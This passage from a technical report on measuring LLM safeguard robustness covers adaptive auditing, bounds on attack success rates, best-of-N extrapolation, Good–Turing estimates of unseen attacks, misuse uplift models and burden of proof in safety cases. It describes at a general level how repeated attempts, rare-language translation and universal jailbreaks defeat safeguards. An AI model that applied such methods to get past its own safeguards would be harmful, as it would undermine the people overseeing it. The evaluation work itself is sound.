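Accuracy in biology and physics was at least 85%, the threshold q. A failure mode had to cover at least 5% of inputs. Each audit had a budget of 40 rounds before it tested the auditor's null and could use up to 250 questions in total. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 replicates of each setting. The auditor chose from existing questions in one version and from questions written by a language model in another.

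The adaptive auditor was a program that trained small neural networks after every answer to predict where the system would fail. If it found a large enough group with predicted scores below the threshold, it tested that group. Otherwise, it explored. Zhou and colleagues compared it with an auditor that sampled evenly from the known subjects and levels, one that learned where to look from 30 extra questions before the audit, and one that was given the fault at the start.

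They also compared several betting strategies. The most successful one changed the size of the bet as results came in and split the stake among bets that started at different times. An auditor needs some rounds to find a fault, and splitting the stake keeps early losses from using it all up.

The adaptive auditor detected the planted faults much more often than the auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan. The auditor that knew the fault did best and could reject the model's null after only 15 to 25 questions. This is the best case, since a real auditor would not know where the fault was.

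When there was no planted fault, no method reported one. Zero false alarms in 100 replicates gives an upper bound of 2.95% on the false alarm rate, which is consistent with the guaranteed 5% limit. The system usually passed the audit, but it took longer with the more adaptive auditors because they were better at finding the questions it handled worst. Changing the budget from 40 rounds to 10 or 70 gave similar results.

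### A language model that reads clinical notes

The other main experiment used a real system, a language model that extracts information about patients' circumstances from clinical notes. It looks for 28 categories, such as housing problems, substance use and personal contacts. Human experts had annotated 81 notes for all 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons between the system's answers and theirs.

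The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 83%, so a test of average performance with enough data would have passed the system even though 11 categories were below the threshold. Each category made up about 3.6% of the comparisons, so a group large enough to count as a failure mode had to include parts of at least two categories.

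Over 40 replicates with up to 400 comparisons each, the same betting method as before detected the failure more often and with fewer comparisons than every alternative except an auditor that was given the weak categories in advance, which did better. The adaptive auditor had no access to the categories' accuracy, but it learned to sample the weak ones more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it.

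These results show that the method can find large faults with little data. But all the auditors were automated and looked for errors in ordinary tasks, so we can't tell from this work how well the method suits red teaming by people. Zhou and colleagues recommend studying teams of people and AI agents next.

Red teams also tend to write their own attacks instead of drawing them at random from real inputs, and Zhou and colleagues discuss how this changes the conclusions. A failure mode the auditor finds may then be rarer in real use than the minimum size ε, and a pass applies only to the mix of inputs the auditor produced.

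### Weak auditors

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the results are only as reliable as the auditor. In the GPQA experiment, the auditors with fixed sampling plans often missed the planted fault, so the faulty system frequently passed. Zhou and colleagues describe these passes as mathematically correct, because the system did pass those audits, but warn that readers could mistake them for evidence of robustness. They relate this to the criticism that badly designed red teaming is "security theater".

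A very weak auditor can pass a system quickly. Suppose the threshold is 90% resisted, the budget is 40 rounds, and the auditor bets on 95%. Each resisted attack from round 40 onwards multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. If the auditor sends only requests that the system always refuses, the stake exceeds 20 after 56 of these multiplications, in round 95, and the system passes even if it would fail on every other kind of request.

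The developer therefore benefits from choosing a weak auditor, much as it benefits from a small test under the safe null. A small budget also helps the developer, because it gives the auditor less time to find a fault before the system can start earning a pass. Zhou and colleagues advise larger budgets for systems that could do serious harm and for rarer faults. A weak auditor's test is not severe however long it runs, but they leave measuring an auditor's quality to future work. Planting faults, as they did in GPQA, is one way to measure it and would serve the same purpose as the positive controls that Kaur recommends.

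### Thresholds for rare harms

The thresholds in these experiments are far looser than those that matter for catastrophic misuse. With q at 85% and a minimum group size of 5%, a system that failed 15% of the time on every kind of input would satisfy the model's null. So would a system that always failed on 0.75% of inputs and never on the rest, because its worst group of the minimum size would still score 85%. If the failures were answers to dangerous requests, this second system would give 7,500 such answers per million inputs.

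Stricter thresholds affect the two bets differently. An auditor who suspected the translation flaw could bet on its 40% success rate against the null that at least 99% of attempts fail in every large group. One success would multiply the stake by 40, so a success on the first or second attempt would reject the null.

Certification still takes many attempts, because the stake grows very slowly when almost every attack is expected to fail. Even if the auditor bets on a success rate of zero, the stake reaches 20 only after as many failed attempts as the exact test needs, and the auditor can start counting them only after using up the budget.

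## From attack success rate to residual risk

The attack success rate describes a single attempt, while residual risk depends on all the attempts people make after release, what the successful ones let them do, and attacks that no red team has thought of. A bound such as report C's 0.99% is therefore one input to an estimate of residual risk, and often the only one with a confidence level.

### The chain from an attempt to harm

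The simplest version of the calculation multiplies five quantities. Suppose the forbidden behaviour is writing messages for a fraud. In the table, the success rate is report C's upper bound and the other values are invented.

| Link | Value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000,000 | The number does not grow when attackers hear that attacks work |
| Successes per attempt | 0.994% | Real attempts resemble the tested ones |
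| Share of successes that help the attacker | 10% | The answers that experts rated are typical of those attackers get |
| Harm per useful success | $500 | The average includes rare, very large losses |
| Share of harm that detection and response fail to prevent | 50% | Attackers do not learn to avoid detection |

The product of the five figures is about $248,000 a year. Only one of the figures is a 95% bound, so the product is not a 95% bound on expected harm. Suppose the 10% comes from experts who read 20 successful answers from a weaker system and found two of them useful. The 95% upper bound on that share is 28.3%, and using it instead of 10% would raise the estimate of expected harm to about $700,000 a year.

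Putting a 95% bound on every link would not guarantee 95% confidence for the whole chain. Each bound can be too low 5% of the time, so the chance that all five hold could be as low as 75%. If one bound fails, the product may still be high enough because the other bounds are usually too high, but it may not be. To guarantee 95% for the whole chain, the developer could apply the Bonferroni correction and use a 99% bound at each link, which would raise Report C's bound from 0.99% to 1.52%.

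Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer if the links are related. Suppose 90% of attempts could each cause $10 of harm, the other 10% could each cause $1,000, and 1% of all attempts succeed. If both kinds have the same success rate, the expected harm is $1.09 per attempt. If only the serious kind ever succeeds, it is $10 per attempt, about nine times as much for the same overall attack success rate.

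### Repeated attempts

If the true rate were at report C's upper bound, the claim "below 1%" would still be true, but an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. A million attempts would produce about 9,900 successes.

A developer might want to claim instead that a persistent attacker has less than a 1% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. That requires a rate below about 0.01% per attempt, and a red team would need 29,808 attempts without a success to support that claim. Limiting the number of attempts is easier. If the developer closed each account after ten attempts, the 63% would fall to 9.5%, provided attackers couldn't open new accounts.

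These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. If some requests are easier than others and an attacker retries the same one, each further attempt adds less, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen request succeeds at least once. The average rate per attempt is 1% in every column.

| Attempts at the same request | Every request has a 1% rate | Rates vary | One request in 100 always works |
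|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |

In the third column, the rates follow a beta distribution (α = 0.1, β = 9.9), so most requests have a rate far below 1% and a few have a much higher rate.

Unequal rates don't protect against an attacker who will accept any success. If the attacker picks a new request at random each time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63% in all three cases. The developer therefore needs to know whether attackers want an answer to one specific request or would accept an answer to any of many requests.

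### Extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER for estimating this curve from a small test. The tester makes n attempts at each request and fits a beta distribution to the numbers of successes. The share of requests that would succeed at least once in N attempts is then approximately

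1 − (1 − share that succeeded within n) × (n/N)^α

The fitted value of α determines how quickly further attempts break the remaining requests. With α = 0.37, one of the values in the paper, about 43% of the unbroken requests remain unbroken after a tenfold increase in attempts. If a quarter of the requests had resisted 100 attempts, about 11% would resist 1,000. A higher α means the attack success rate grows faster, although Feng and colleagues mistakenly state the reverse in one passage.

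SABER was tested on 159 harmful requests, using every combination of three attack methods, two models and two judges. For each request, the true curve was established from 10,000 attempts. SABER was given only 100 of those and used to predict the result at 1,000 attempts. Its average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

The simpler method assumes each request's true success rate equals its observed rate, so it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. A request with a true rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing that result, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. SABER avoids this error by using the other requests to estimate how many requests with no observed successes have low but nonzero success rates.

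SABER's remaining errors tend to make systems look safer than they are. In the main results, its prediction was too low for nine of the 12 combinations and too high for two. The beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in only nine of the 12. All the requests came from one benchmark, and Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values may change with another set of requests. If some requests can never succeed, the true curve levels off below 100%. The paper includes a version of the formula for this case, but it would be hard to tell from a short test whether a request can never succeed or succeeds very rarely.

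The method was also not tested on systems like the one in the developer's claim. The fitted distributions imply average success rates of about 3% or more per attempt, and at least 72% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts. The method fails for a zero-success result such as report C, because the best-fitting distribution puts every request at a rate of zero, and the formula then predicts no successes however many attempts attackers make.

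### Forecasting before anything has succeeded

A tester can get more information from failed attempts by measuring how close they came to success. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces a forbidden output, even if none appears during the test. They can calculate the probability of a particular output from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word or word fragment.

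The forecast relies on a regular pattern among the most dangerous queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the output, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, so the tenfold increase in queries multiplied the negative logarithm by two-thirds. If the pattern continues, it will be 6.1 for the worst query in 10,000 and 4.1 for the worst in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extend it.

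They tried this on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using queries that sought information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their tests of the worst-query forecast, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler alternative.

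Forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten are useful for spotting a problem that would appear only at scale, but they are too imprecise to settle whether a rate is below 1%. With that margin of error, a forecast of 1% could mean a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is a rough proxy for useful help.

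Jones and colleagues combine the probabilities of different queries with the formula

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where each p is the probability for one query. If 9,999 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance, the result is 9.5%. Adding a single query with a 10% chance raises it to 18.6%, so one weak point can matter as much as thousands of strong ones. The forecast therefore depends on the test set containing queries from the dangerous end of the distribution. It also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt.

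### When real requests differ from test requests

That assumption can fail completely. Kaur shows that zero successes on one distribution of requests place no upper limit on the success rate for another. Suppose the system always complies with one kind of request, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all real attempts. The test will probably record no successes, and the success rate in deployment will be close to 100%.

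A developer therefore needs a linking assumption that limits how much the two distributions can differ. For example, it could assume that no kind of request is more than three times as common in deployment as in the test. The success rate in deployment can then be at most three times the rate in the test, so report C's bound becomes 2.98%. To support a claim of "below 1%" for deployment, the developer would need 898 test attempts without a success.

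A different linking assumption is that the test covered all but a small share of real attempts. If it missed 1% of them, and those always succeed, report C's bound rises to 1.98%. For the report to support "below 1%" under this assumption, the test could have missed no more than about 0.006% of attempts, or one in 15,000, and no red team could be that sure of its coverage.

Kaur tried to measure how far apart the distributions are in practice. The study compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity used the words in each prompt, and the other used a neural network's representation of the prompt's meaning.

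| Comparison | Similarity by words | Similarity by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to real queries. On other measures, the two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as each differed from the real queries, so using both does not ensure that a test represents deployment.

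Kaur cautions that the real queries came from ordinary use, which an attack benchmark is supposed to differ from. The benchmark could still resemble what attackers send. Checking this would require a large collection of real attack attempts, and Kaur knows of no public one. The measurements are therefore a good reason not to apply a benchmark result to ordinary users, but they provide little evidence about the claim in reports A, B and C, which concerns attacks. A similarity score also cannot be converted into a linking assumption such as "at most three times as common".

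### Attacks nobody has found

A linking assumption covers known kinds of attack whose frequency is uncertain. To estimate how much the red team has missed altogether, a tester can use the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while working on German naval codes in the Second World War. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind:

probability of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

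Suppose a red team has recorded 200 successful attacks on a weak system and sorted them by technique. Five techniques account for 194 of the successes, and six others worked once each. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next successful attack has about a 6/200, or 3%, chance of using a technique not on the list.

If we remove one of the 200 successes at random, its technique will be missing from the other 199 only if it occurred once, which has a probability of 6/200. Treating the removed success as the next one observed, 6/200 estimates the probability that the next success uses a new technique.

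Software testers use the estimate in fuzzing, where they run a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. Marcel Böhme introduced this use in *STADS* (2018). Testers can learn from a fuzzing campaign even if it finds no errors, because they can record which parts of the program each input reached. If 50 paths through the program were each reached exactly once in a million inputs, the next input has about a 0.005% chance of reaching a new path.

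*Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) defines residual risk in this setting as the probability that the next input reveals a bug. If new bugs appear only in new code, that probability is at most the probability of reaching new code. An estimate of the latter is then a cautious estimate of residual risk, even when the campaign has found no bugs. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* presents this as the estimate's main advantage.

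Red teams can't easily copy this method, because a language model has no obvious equivalent of a path that an attack must open before it can succeed. If the team counts only successes, the estimate depends on how the team sorts them by technique. Report A's estimate is 3/500, or 0.6% per attempt, if its three successes used different techniques, and zero if they all used the same one. The estimates for Reports B and C are zero because those reports contain no successes. A result of zero reflects a lack of information, as it does with the normal approximation.

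Even with many successes, the estimate is not a 95% bound. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply it to reports from people who try software before its release. They call the result a conservative upper bound but prove only that it is too high on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the average estimate was 8.1% and the average true value was 7.7%. The estimate was at or above the true value in only 57% of samples.

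*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a margin of error that does hold with a stated probability. At 95% confidence with N observations, it is

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N)

With 200 successful attacks, the margin is 36 percentage points, so the true value behind the 3% estimate could be as high as 39%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 257,000 successes. The formula has to hold for every possible distribution, which makes it so cautious that a red team is unlikely to collect enough successes for it to be useful.

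A new attack strategy is a more serious problem for the 3% estimate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits its guarantee for fuzzing to attackers whose resources are similar to or less than the tester's and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. The 3% estimate likewise applies only to the next success by someone who searches as the red team did. If all 200 successes came from requests in English and attackers then learn to translate their requests into a rare language, most of their successes could be new to the red team. The estimate could not have predicted this, because it uses only what the old way of searching found. Even without a new strategy, an adaptive red team violates the assumption that the search method stays the same, because it changes how it searches as it learns.

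Recent work applies Good–Turing estimates to machine learning, but no published study appears to use them for attacks on language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses a Good–Turing estimate to analyse facts that occur once in training data. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) estimates how much of a model's output has yet to appear in repeated samples, and notes that counting paraphrases as separate kinds of output inflates the estimate.

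*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) studies situations that a system's data cover poorly. Using data from wearable sensors and from 275 hospital admissions, it estimates that about 95% of what the system would meet in use belongs to situations seen fewer than five times. For the wearable data, dividing the situations more finely raised that share. A red team that sorted its attacks by technique would face the same problem, because it would have to decide whether a small variation counts as a new technique.

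### An uplift model for misuse

Clymer and colleagues work through a chain from red teaming to harm in their example safety case. Their attackers are novices who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and the question is how much an AI assistant would help them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would make.
2. Each red teamer tries to get the requests answered. The result is a curve showing how many requests they fulfilled against the time they spent evading safeguards.
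3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost, which a separate team measures, and combines the curves.
4. An uplift model converts the evasion time into expected harm per year.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, this model provides the link between the performance of safeguards and an overall estimate of risk. Its central formula is

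risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

In this formula, an "attempt" is a whole project lasting weeks, not one prompt. The chance of success depends on how much time the person spends on the project, and safeguards reduce that chance by using up some of the time. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant, and the safety case requires it to stay below a threshold.

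For example, suppose 50 people a year each work for 100 days on an attempt, and a success causes $10 million of damage. Each person's chance of success is 0.1% without the assistant and 1% with an unprotected one. With safeguards, evading them takes 60 of the 100 days, so the person makes only as much progress as in 40 days with an unprotected assistant, and the chance of success is 0.3%.

| Scenario | Chance of success | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
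|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | $0.5 million | None |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | $5 million | $4.5 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.3% | $1.5 million | $1 million |

If the threshold is $2 million, the developer can release the assistant with safeguards but not without them. (The formula that Clymer and colleagues print for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake. Taken literally, it would mean that a safeguarded assistant could never add risk.)

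A developer could also use an attack success rate in this model. If each attempt takes five minutes and succeeds at most 0.994% of the time, as in report C, getting one request answered takes at least 8.4 hours on average, and 100 requests take at least 839 hours. But if the first success reveals a universal jailbreak, a method that works for every request, the other 99 requests take almost no time, so the same bound on p is compatible with a total of about 8.4 hours. Measuring the time directly, as Clymer and colleagues do, distinguishes these cases.

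The developer estimates evasion times from a limited number of red teamers, but the model accounts only for variation from person to person, not for sampling uncertainty about the distribution itself. If six red teamers all needed at least 60 days, up to 39% of similar people could still need less, by the same formula as for zero successes. If evasion really took only 20 of the 100 days and the chance of success rose to 0.8%, the uplift would be $3.5 million and the assistant would fail the test.

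Clymer and colleagues rely on cautious inputs instead of confidence intervals. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the chances of success, and the safety case cites expert assessment as evidence that these estimates are conservative. They describe the result as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and warn that excessive caution could amount to "crying wolf". Cautious choices compound, so doubling each of three factors that the model multiplies makes the estimated risk eight times as high. Without a probability for each choice, a reader can't tell whether the final figure has a 60% or a 99.9% chance of being high enough.

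The model also uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant. If the assistant encouraged more people to try, the developer would have to account for this in the other inputs.

The safety case includes a plan for responding to undiscovered attacks instead of an estimate of their probability. Red teaming continues after release, and the developer commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within one month if the forecast risk approaches the threshold. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, but the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough. The plan works because the attackers in the scenario need a long time to do harm. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it would fail for harms that take only a few days.

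### A complete statement for report C

A statement of residual risk should let readers check each link and see which figures come from data. For the link from test to success rate, Kaur proposes a reporting template that developers would fill in for each kind of harm and each model. The table applies it to report C, with some fields combined, assuming that the red team wrote ten versions of each of 30 templates and collected one response to each version.

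| Field | Entry for report C |
|---|---|
| Harm and attacker | Help with fraud, sought by people without special skills |
| Procedure and unit | Fixed list of prompts; each prompt is one attempt |
| Attempts and successes | 300 and 0 |
| Correlation within templates | At most 0.1, assumed from tests of a weaker system |
| Effective number of attempts | 158 |
| Exact 95% upper bound | 0.99% |
| 95% upper bound allowing for correlation | 1.42% |
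| Power at a true rate of 0.1% | 74% if attempts are independent; zero with the assumed correlation |
| Evidence required | Odds of elevated risk cut to a tenth, given even prior odds and a wrongful release ten times as costly as a needless delay |
| Success rates if unsafe and if safe | 1% and 0.5%, both assumed; no positive control |
| Discrimination per attempt | 0.007 bits |
| Likelihood ratio achieved | 0.22, or 0.35 with the assumed correlation; 0.1 required |
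| Similarity to real requests | Not measured |
| Consistency across rewordings | Not measured |
| Success of attack families left out of the test | Not measured |
| Could a larger test settle the claim? | Yes, for example with 43 templates of ten prompts |
| Claim supported | Success rate below 1.42% for prompts like those tested |

The power is zero with the assumed correlation because even a perfect result from 30 templates has a p-value of 0.12.

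Kaur's template has no field for the judge's error rates or the stopping rule, and it ends at the success rate. A developer would have to add these, along with the remaining links of the chain. With the invented figures from the fraud example, a full statement for report C could read:

> The judge found no successful attack in 300 prompts written from 30 templates, a number fixed in advance. Allowing for correlation within templates of up to 0.1, the success rate for prompts of this kind is below 1.42% at 95% confidence, which does not support the claim of "below 1%". The share of successes that the judge misses is unknown, and any misses would raise the bound. At a million attempts a year, up to about 14,200 could succeed under this bound. If 10% of those successes are useful, each useful one causes $500 of harm and the response prevents half of it, the expected harm is up to $355,000 a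 year. These three figures and the number of attempts are judgements, so the total has no confidence level. The estimate assumes that real attackers send requests like those in the test. It does not cover techniques missing from the 30 templates, and it no longer holds if the model or its safeguards change or a new technique becomes known.

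## Which null a safety case should adopt

Once the calculation allows for correlated attempts, report C neither establishes a rate below 1% nor shows a breach. Whether the developer may release the system then depends on who has to prove what. The argument for the unsafe null puts the burden on the developer, and it has three premises:

- The developer is the one making a claim, which is that the system is safe.
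- Releasing a system that only seems safe costs more than delaying one that really is safe.
- The developer controls the size of the test.

If these premises are true, the developer should have to reject the null hypothesis that attacks succeed too often. This rule is right for a safety case about serious harm written before release. But the premise about costs is false for some harms, and monitoring after release requires the null hypothesis that the system is safe.

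### Who makes the claim

In law, whoever makes a claim ordinarily has to prove it. The International Court of Justice expects this of every party to a dispute, according to *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks*. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) describes a statistical counterpart, in which the null hypothesis is everything the claim excludes. If a safety case claims that the attack success rate is below 1%, it should therefore adopt the unsafe null, that the rate is 1% or higher.

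The same rule can favour the developer. A regulator who wants to withdraw a system because its attack success rate is above 1% is also making a claim and would have to reject the safe null. With reports A and B, neither side can prove its case, so the outcome depends on the default. *The unsteady state and inertia of chemical regulation*, a paper on US law, explains that regulators can assume a new substance is unsafe until someone proves it safe, or the reverse. In a test of 500 attempts with a 1% threshold, the default decides the outcome for any result from two to nine successes.

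A developer who submits a safety case is claiming that its system is safe and should have to support that claim. This doesn't settle which default the law should use for developers who submit nothing. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* endorses the view that burden-of-proof rules are only a means to an end, such as giving more weight to one kind of error than to another. If so, the choice of default depends mainly on how harmful each kind of error is.

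### What each error costs

Needless delay can be a worse error than false certification. With the invented figures from the fraud example, a system with an attack success rate of 1% causes $250,000 of harm a year, and one with a rate of 0.5% causes $125,000, so wrongly approving the first system costs an extra $125,000 a year. If a needless delay would deprive users of $1 million worth of benefits, delay is the worse error. For a system that might help someone build a weapon capable of killing thousands, false certification would almost certainly be worse.

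The developer loses revenue during a delay, while most of the harm from a false certification falls on the public. A developer that weighed only its own losses would therefore accept weaker evidence than the public would want.

Over-refusal is another downside, and a test of the attack success rate can't detect it. If a system refuses every request, its attack success rate is zero and the test would easily reject the unsafe null. Measuring over-refusal requires a separate test with harmless requests. Kaur describes XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts. If a system answered all of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of wrongful refusals would be 1.2%.

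Regulators can consider benefits when they decide what counts as safe. In a 1969 report to the US Food and Drug Administration, quoted in Mayo's *Increasing Public Participation in Controversies Involving Hazards* (1985), a committee weighed a drug's hazards against its value and found the ratio of benefit to risk high enough to call the drug "safe within the intent of legislation". If a regulator has already used the benefits of an AI system to justify a threshold of 1% instead of 0.1%, using them again to justify the safe null would count them twice.

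### Whether costs belong in the standard of proof

MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, traces the argument from inductive risk to the philosophers Richard Rudner and, in its modern form, Heather Douglas. Evidence never completely settles a hypothesis, so scientists who accept or reject one may be wrong. Rudner and Douglas conclude that scientists have a moral duty to consider the consequences of each error when they decide how much evidence is enough. On this view, a 5% limit on false certification is partly a moral judgement, and it may be too lenient when attacks could get an AI to help with weapons and too strict when they could only get help with petty fraud.

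Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses. Douglas objects that scientists can't avoid judgements, because they must choose models and interpret data before they can report a probability. Red teams make such judgements when they decide which borderline answers count as successful attacks.

MacGillivray sides with Jeffrey. Scientists can report results under several assumptions, such as report C's bounds with and without correlated attempts. A formal decision analysis can then combine these results with explicit values. MacGillivray considers null hypothesis testing a poor model for risk assessment, which should estimate risks and the consequences of each option. He also reports the objection that scientists have no special authority to weigh social consequences for everyone else.

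This is good advice for reporting, since "at most 1.42%" is more informative than "not rejected". But someone still has to decide whether to release the system, and a decision rule based on bounds can amount to testing a null hypothesis. A regulator who approves systems only if the upper bound is below 1% is testing the null that the system is unsafe, while one who blocks them only if the lower bound is above 1% is testing the null that it is safe. Comparing expected losses avoids choosing a null, but it requires probabilities and losses that people may dispute.

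### The loss-ratio rule

Kaur proposes a rule based on the loss ratio, L, which is the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one. The expected loss from release is the probability that the system is unsafe times the first of these losses, and the expected loss from delay is the probability that it is safe times the second. Release therefore has the lower expected loss when the odds that the system is unsafe are below 1/L.

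Since a test multiplies the prior odds, O, by the likelihood ratio, the result justifies release if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × O)

Suppose a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the prior odds are even. To justify release, the likelihood ratio of the unsafe hypothesis to the safe one must then be 0.01 or less. If the unsafe hypothesis is an attack success rate of 1% and the safe one is 0.5%, reaching that ratio takes 915 attempts without a success.

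The same formula gives the number of attempts needed for other loss ratios and priors, still comparing 1% with 0.5%:

| Prior probability of the 1% rate | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 478 | 936 |
| 50% | 458 | 915 | 1,372 |
| 90% | 894 | 1,351 | 1,808 |

Multiplying the loss ratio by ten adds only about 457 attempts to the test, but if the harm is ten times rarer, the test needs about ten times as many. People who disagree widely about how bad a disaster would be may therefore agree on a feasible test, as long as the harm is common enough to measure.

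With even prior odds, report C's likelihood ratio justifies release only if a wrongful release is at most 4.5 times as bad as a needless delay. The limits for reports A and B are 1.5 and 1.7. The conventional 5% test, which 299 attempts without a success would pass, is therefore far too lenient in this comparison for anyone who thinks a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay.

The rule can also be more lenient than the unsafe null. If the prior probability of the 1% rate is 10% and the loss ratio is 5, L × O is below 1 and the system passes without any test. A developer who chose both the prior and the loss ratio could approve almost any system. The rule works better if evaluators report the likelihood ratio and a regulator chooses the loss ratio. This would also answer MacGillivray's worry about scientists' authority.

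A developer can legitimately lower the loss ratio by limiting the damage from a mistake. If a staged release with monitoring prevented 90% of the loss, L would fall from 100 to 10, and the number of attempts needed at even odds would fall from 915 to 458.

### Who controls the test

The safe null rewards small tests, so it is a poor choice when the developer decides how many attempts to make. A regulator could remove this incentive by fixing the number. With 1,000 attempts, a system fails a test of the safe null at the 5% level if 16 or more attempts succeed. A system with a 2% attack success rate would fail 85% of the time, but most systems only slightly over the threshold would pass.

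Testers can make a fixed number of attempts and still make weak ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests for misuse work only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw on a cybersecurity benchmark. With better supporting tools from a later project, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Whichever null the testers had chosen, a much larger test with the original tools would have estimated the 5% rate more precisely without showing what the model could do with better tools.

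Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do. An upper bound on the attack success rate is consistent with this because it applies only to attacks like those tested. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Kaur also proposes that independent bodies keep some test prompts secret and assess whether an evaluation's design can support the claim. These measures are equally necessary whether the null is that the model is safe or unsafe.

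### Where the safe null belongs

After release, the question changes from whether to allow a system to whether to interrupt one that people already use. Suppose a developer checks a random sample of 1,000 real attack attempts every month. It could suspend the system when the sample shows a rate above 1%, or whenever the sample fails to show a rate below 1%. At the 5% level, the binomial formula gives these chances of suspension in any month:

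| True attack success rate | Suspended if the safe null is rejected (16 or more successes) | Suspended unless the unsafe null is rejected (5 or more successes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Under 0.01% | 56% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 97% |
| 2% | 85% | Over 99.9% |

An alarm based on the unsafe null would shut down a system more than half of the time even when the system meets the claim. The safe null is the better basis, provided the developer can detect successful attacks. An e-process against the safe null would also limit the risk of a false alarm to 5% over the system's whole life, rather than 5% each month.

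The alarm can use a significance level other than 5%. *Safety vs. efficacy assessment of pharmaceuticals* argues that the evidence needed to act against a drug depends on its balance of risk and benefit. If an ordinary painkiller might cause cancer, weak evidence is enough to withdraw it, because the benefit is modest compared with the suspected risk. An AI developer could similarly set the alarm at 13 successes instead of 16. This would raise the chance of catching a 2% rate from 85% to 96%, but a system with a true rate of exactly 1% would set off a false alarm in 21% of months.

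For rare harms, no feasible test can reject the unsafe null, so a strict rule would block every system. Adopting the safe null would avoid that outcome but would not supply the missing evidence. Suppose the threshold is 0.001% and the test has 2,100 prompts. One successful attack would be enough to reject the safe null, but by Kaur's figures, a system with ten times the permitted rate would produce none 81% of the time. The developer would do better to seek other kinds of evidence, or to limit the damage a failure can do, as the operators of Sizewell B did with a hardware backup.

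### Precedents from medicine and regulation

Other fields also make the applicant disprove the opposite of its claim. *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?*, a reflection paper on the European Food Safety Authority, compares medicines with food. A company has to reject the hypothesis of no effect to show that a medicine works, and the hypothesis that there is an effect to show that a food is safe.

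According to Kaur, early drug approvals relied on the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide led to the modern requirement for large trials with plans fixed in advance. An AI developer can also run large tests and fix the plans in advance, but a model, unlike a drug, faces attackers who search for its weaknesses.

The Authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* starts field studies from the unsafe null, which assumes harm, because earlier, simpler tests have failed to exclude a risk. An AI developer could likewise first test whether a model has a dangerous capability and, if it does, require tests of its safeguards to reject the unsafe null. The first stage is less reliable for AI, however, because better tools can reveal a capability that the first test missed. AI safeguards also face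 attackers who search for ways to defeat them, and pesticide field studies have no equivalent.

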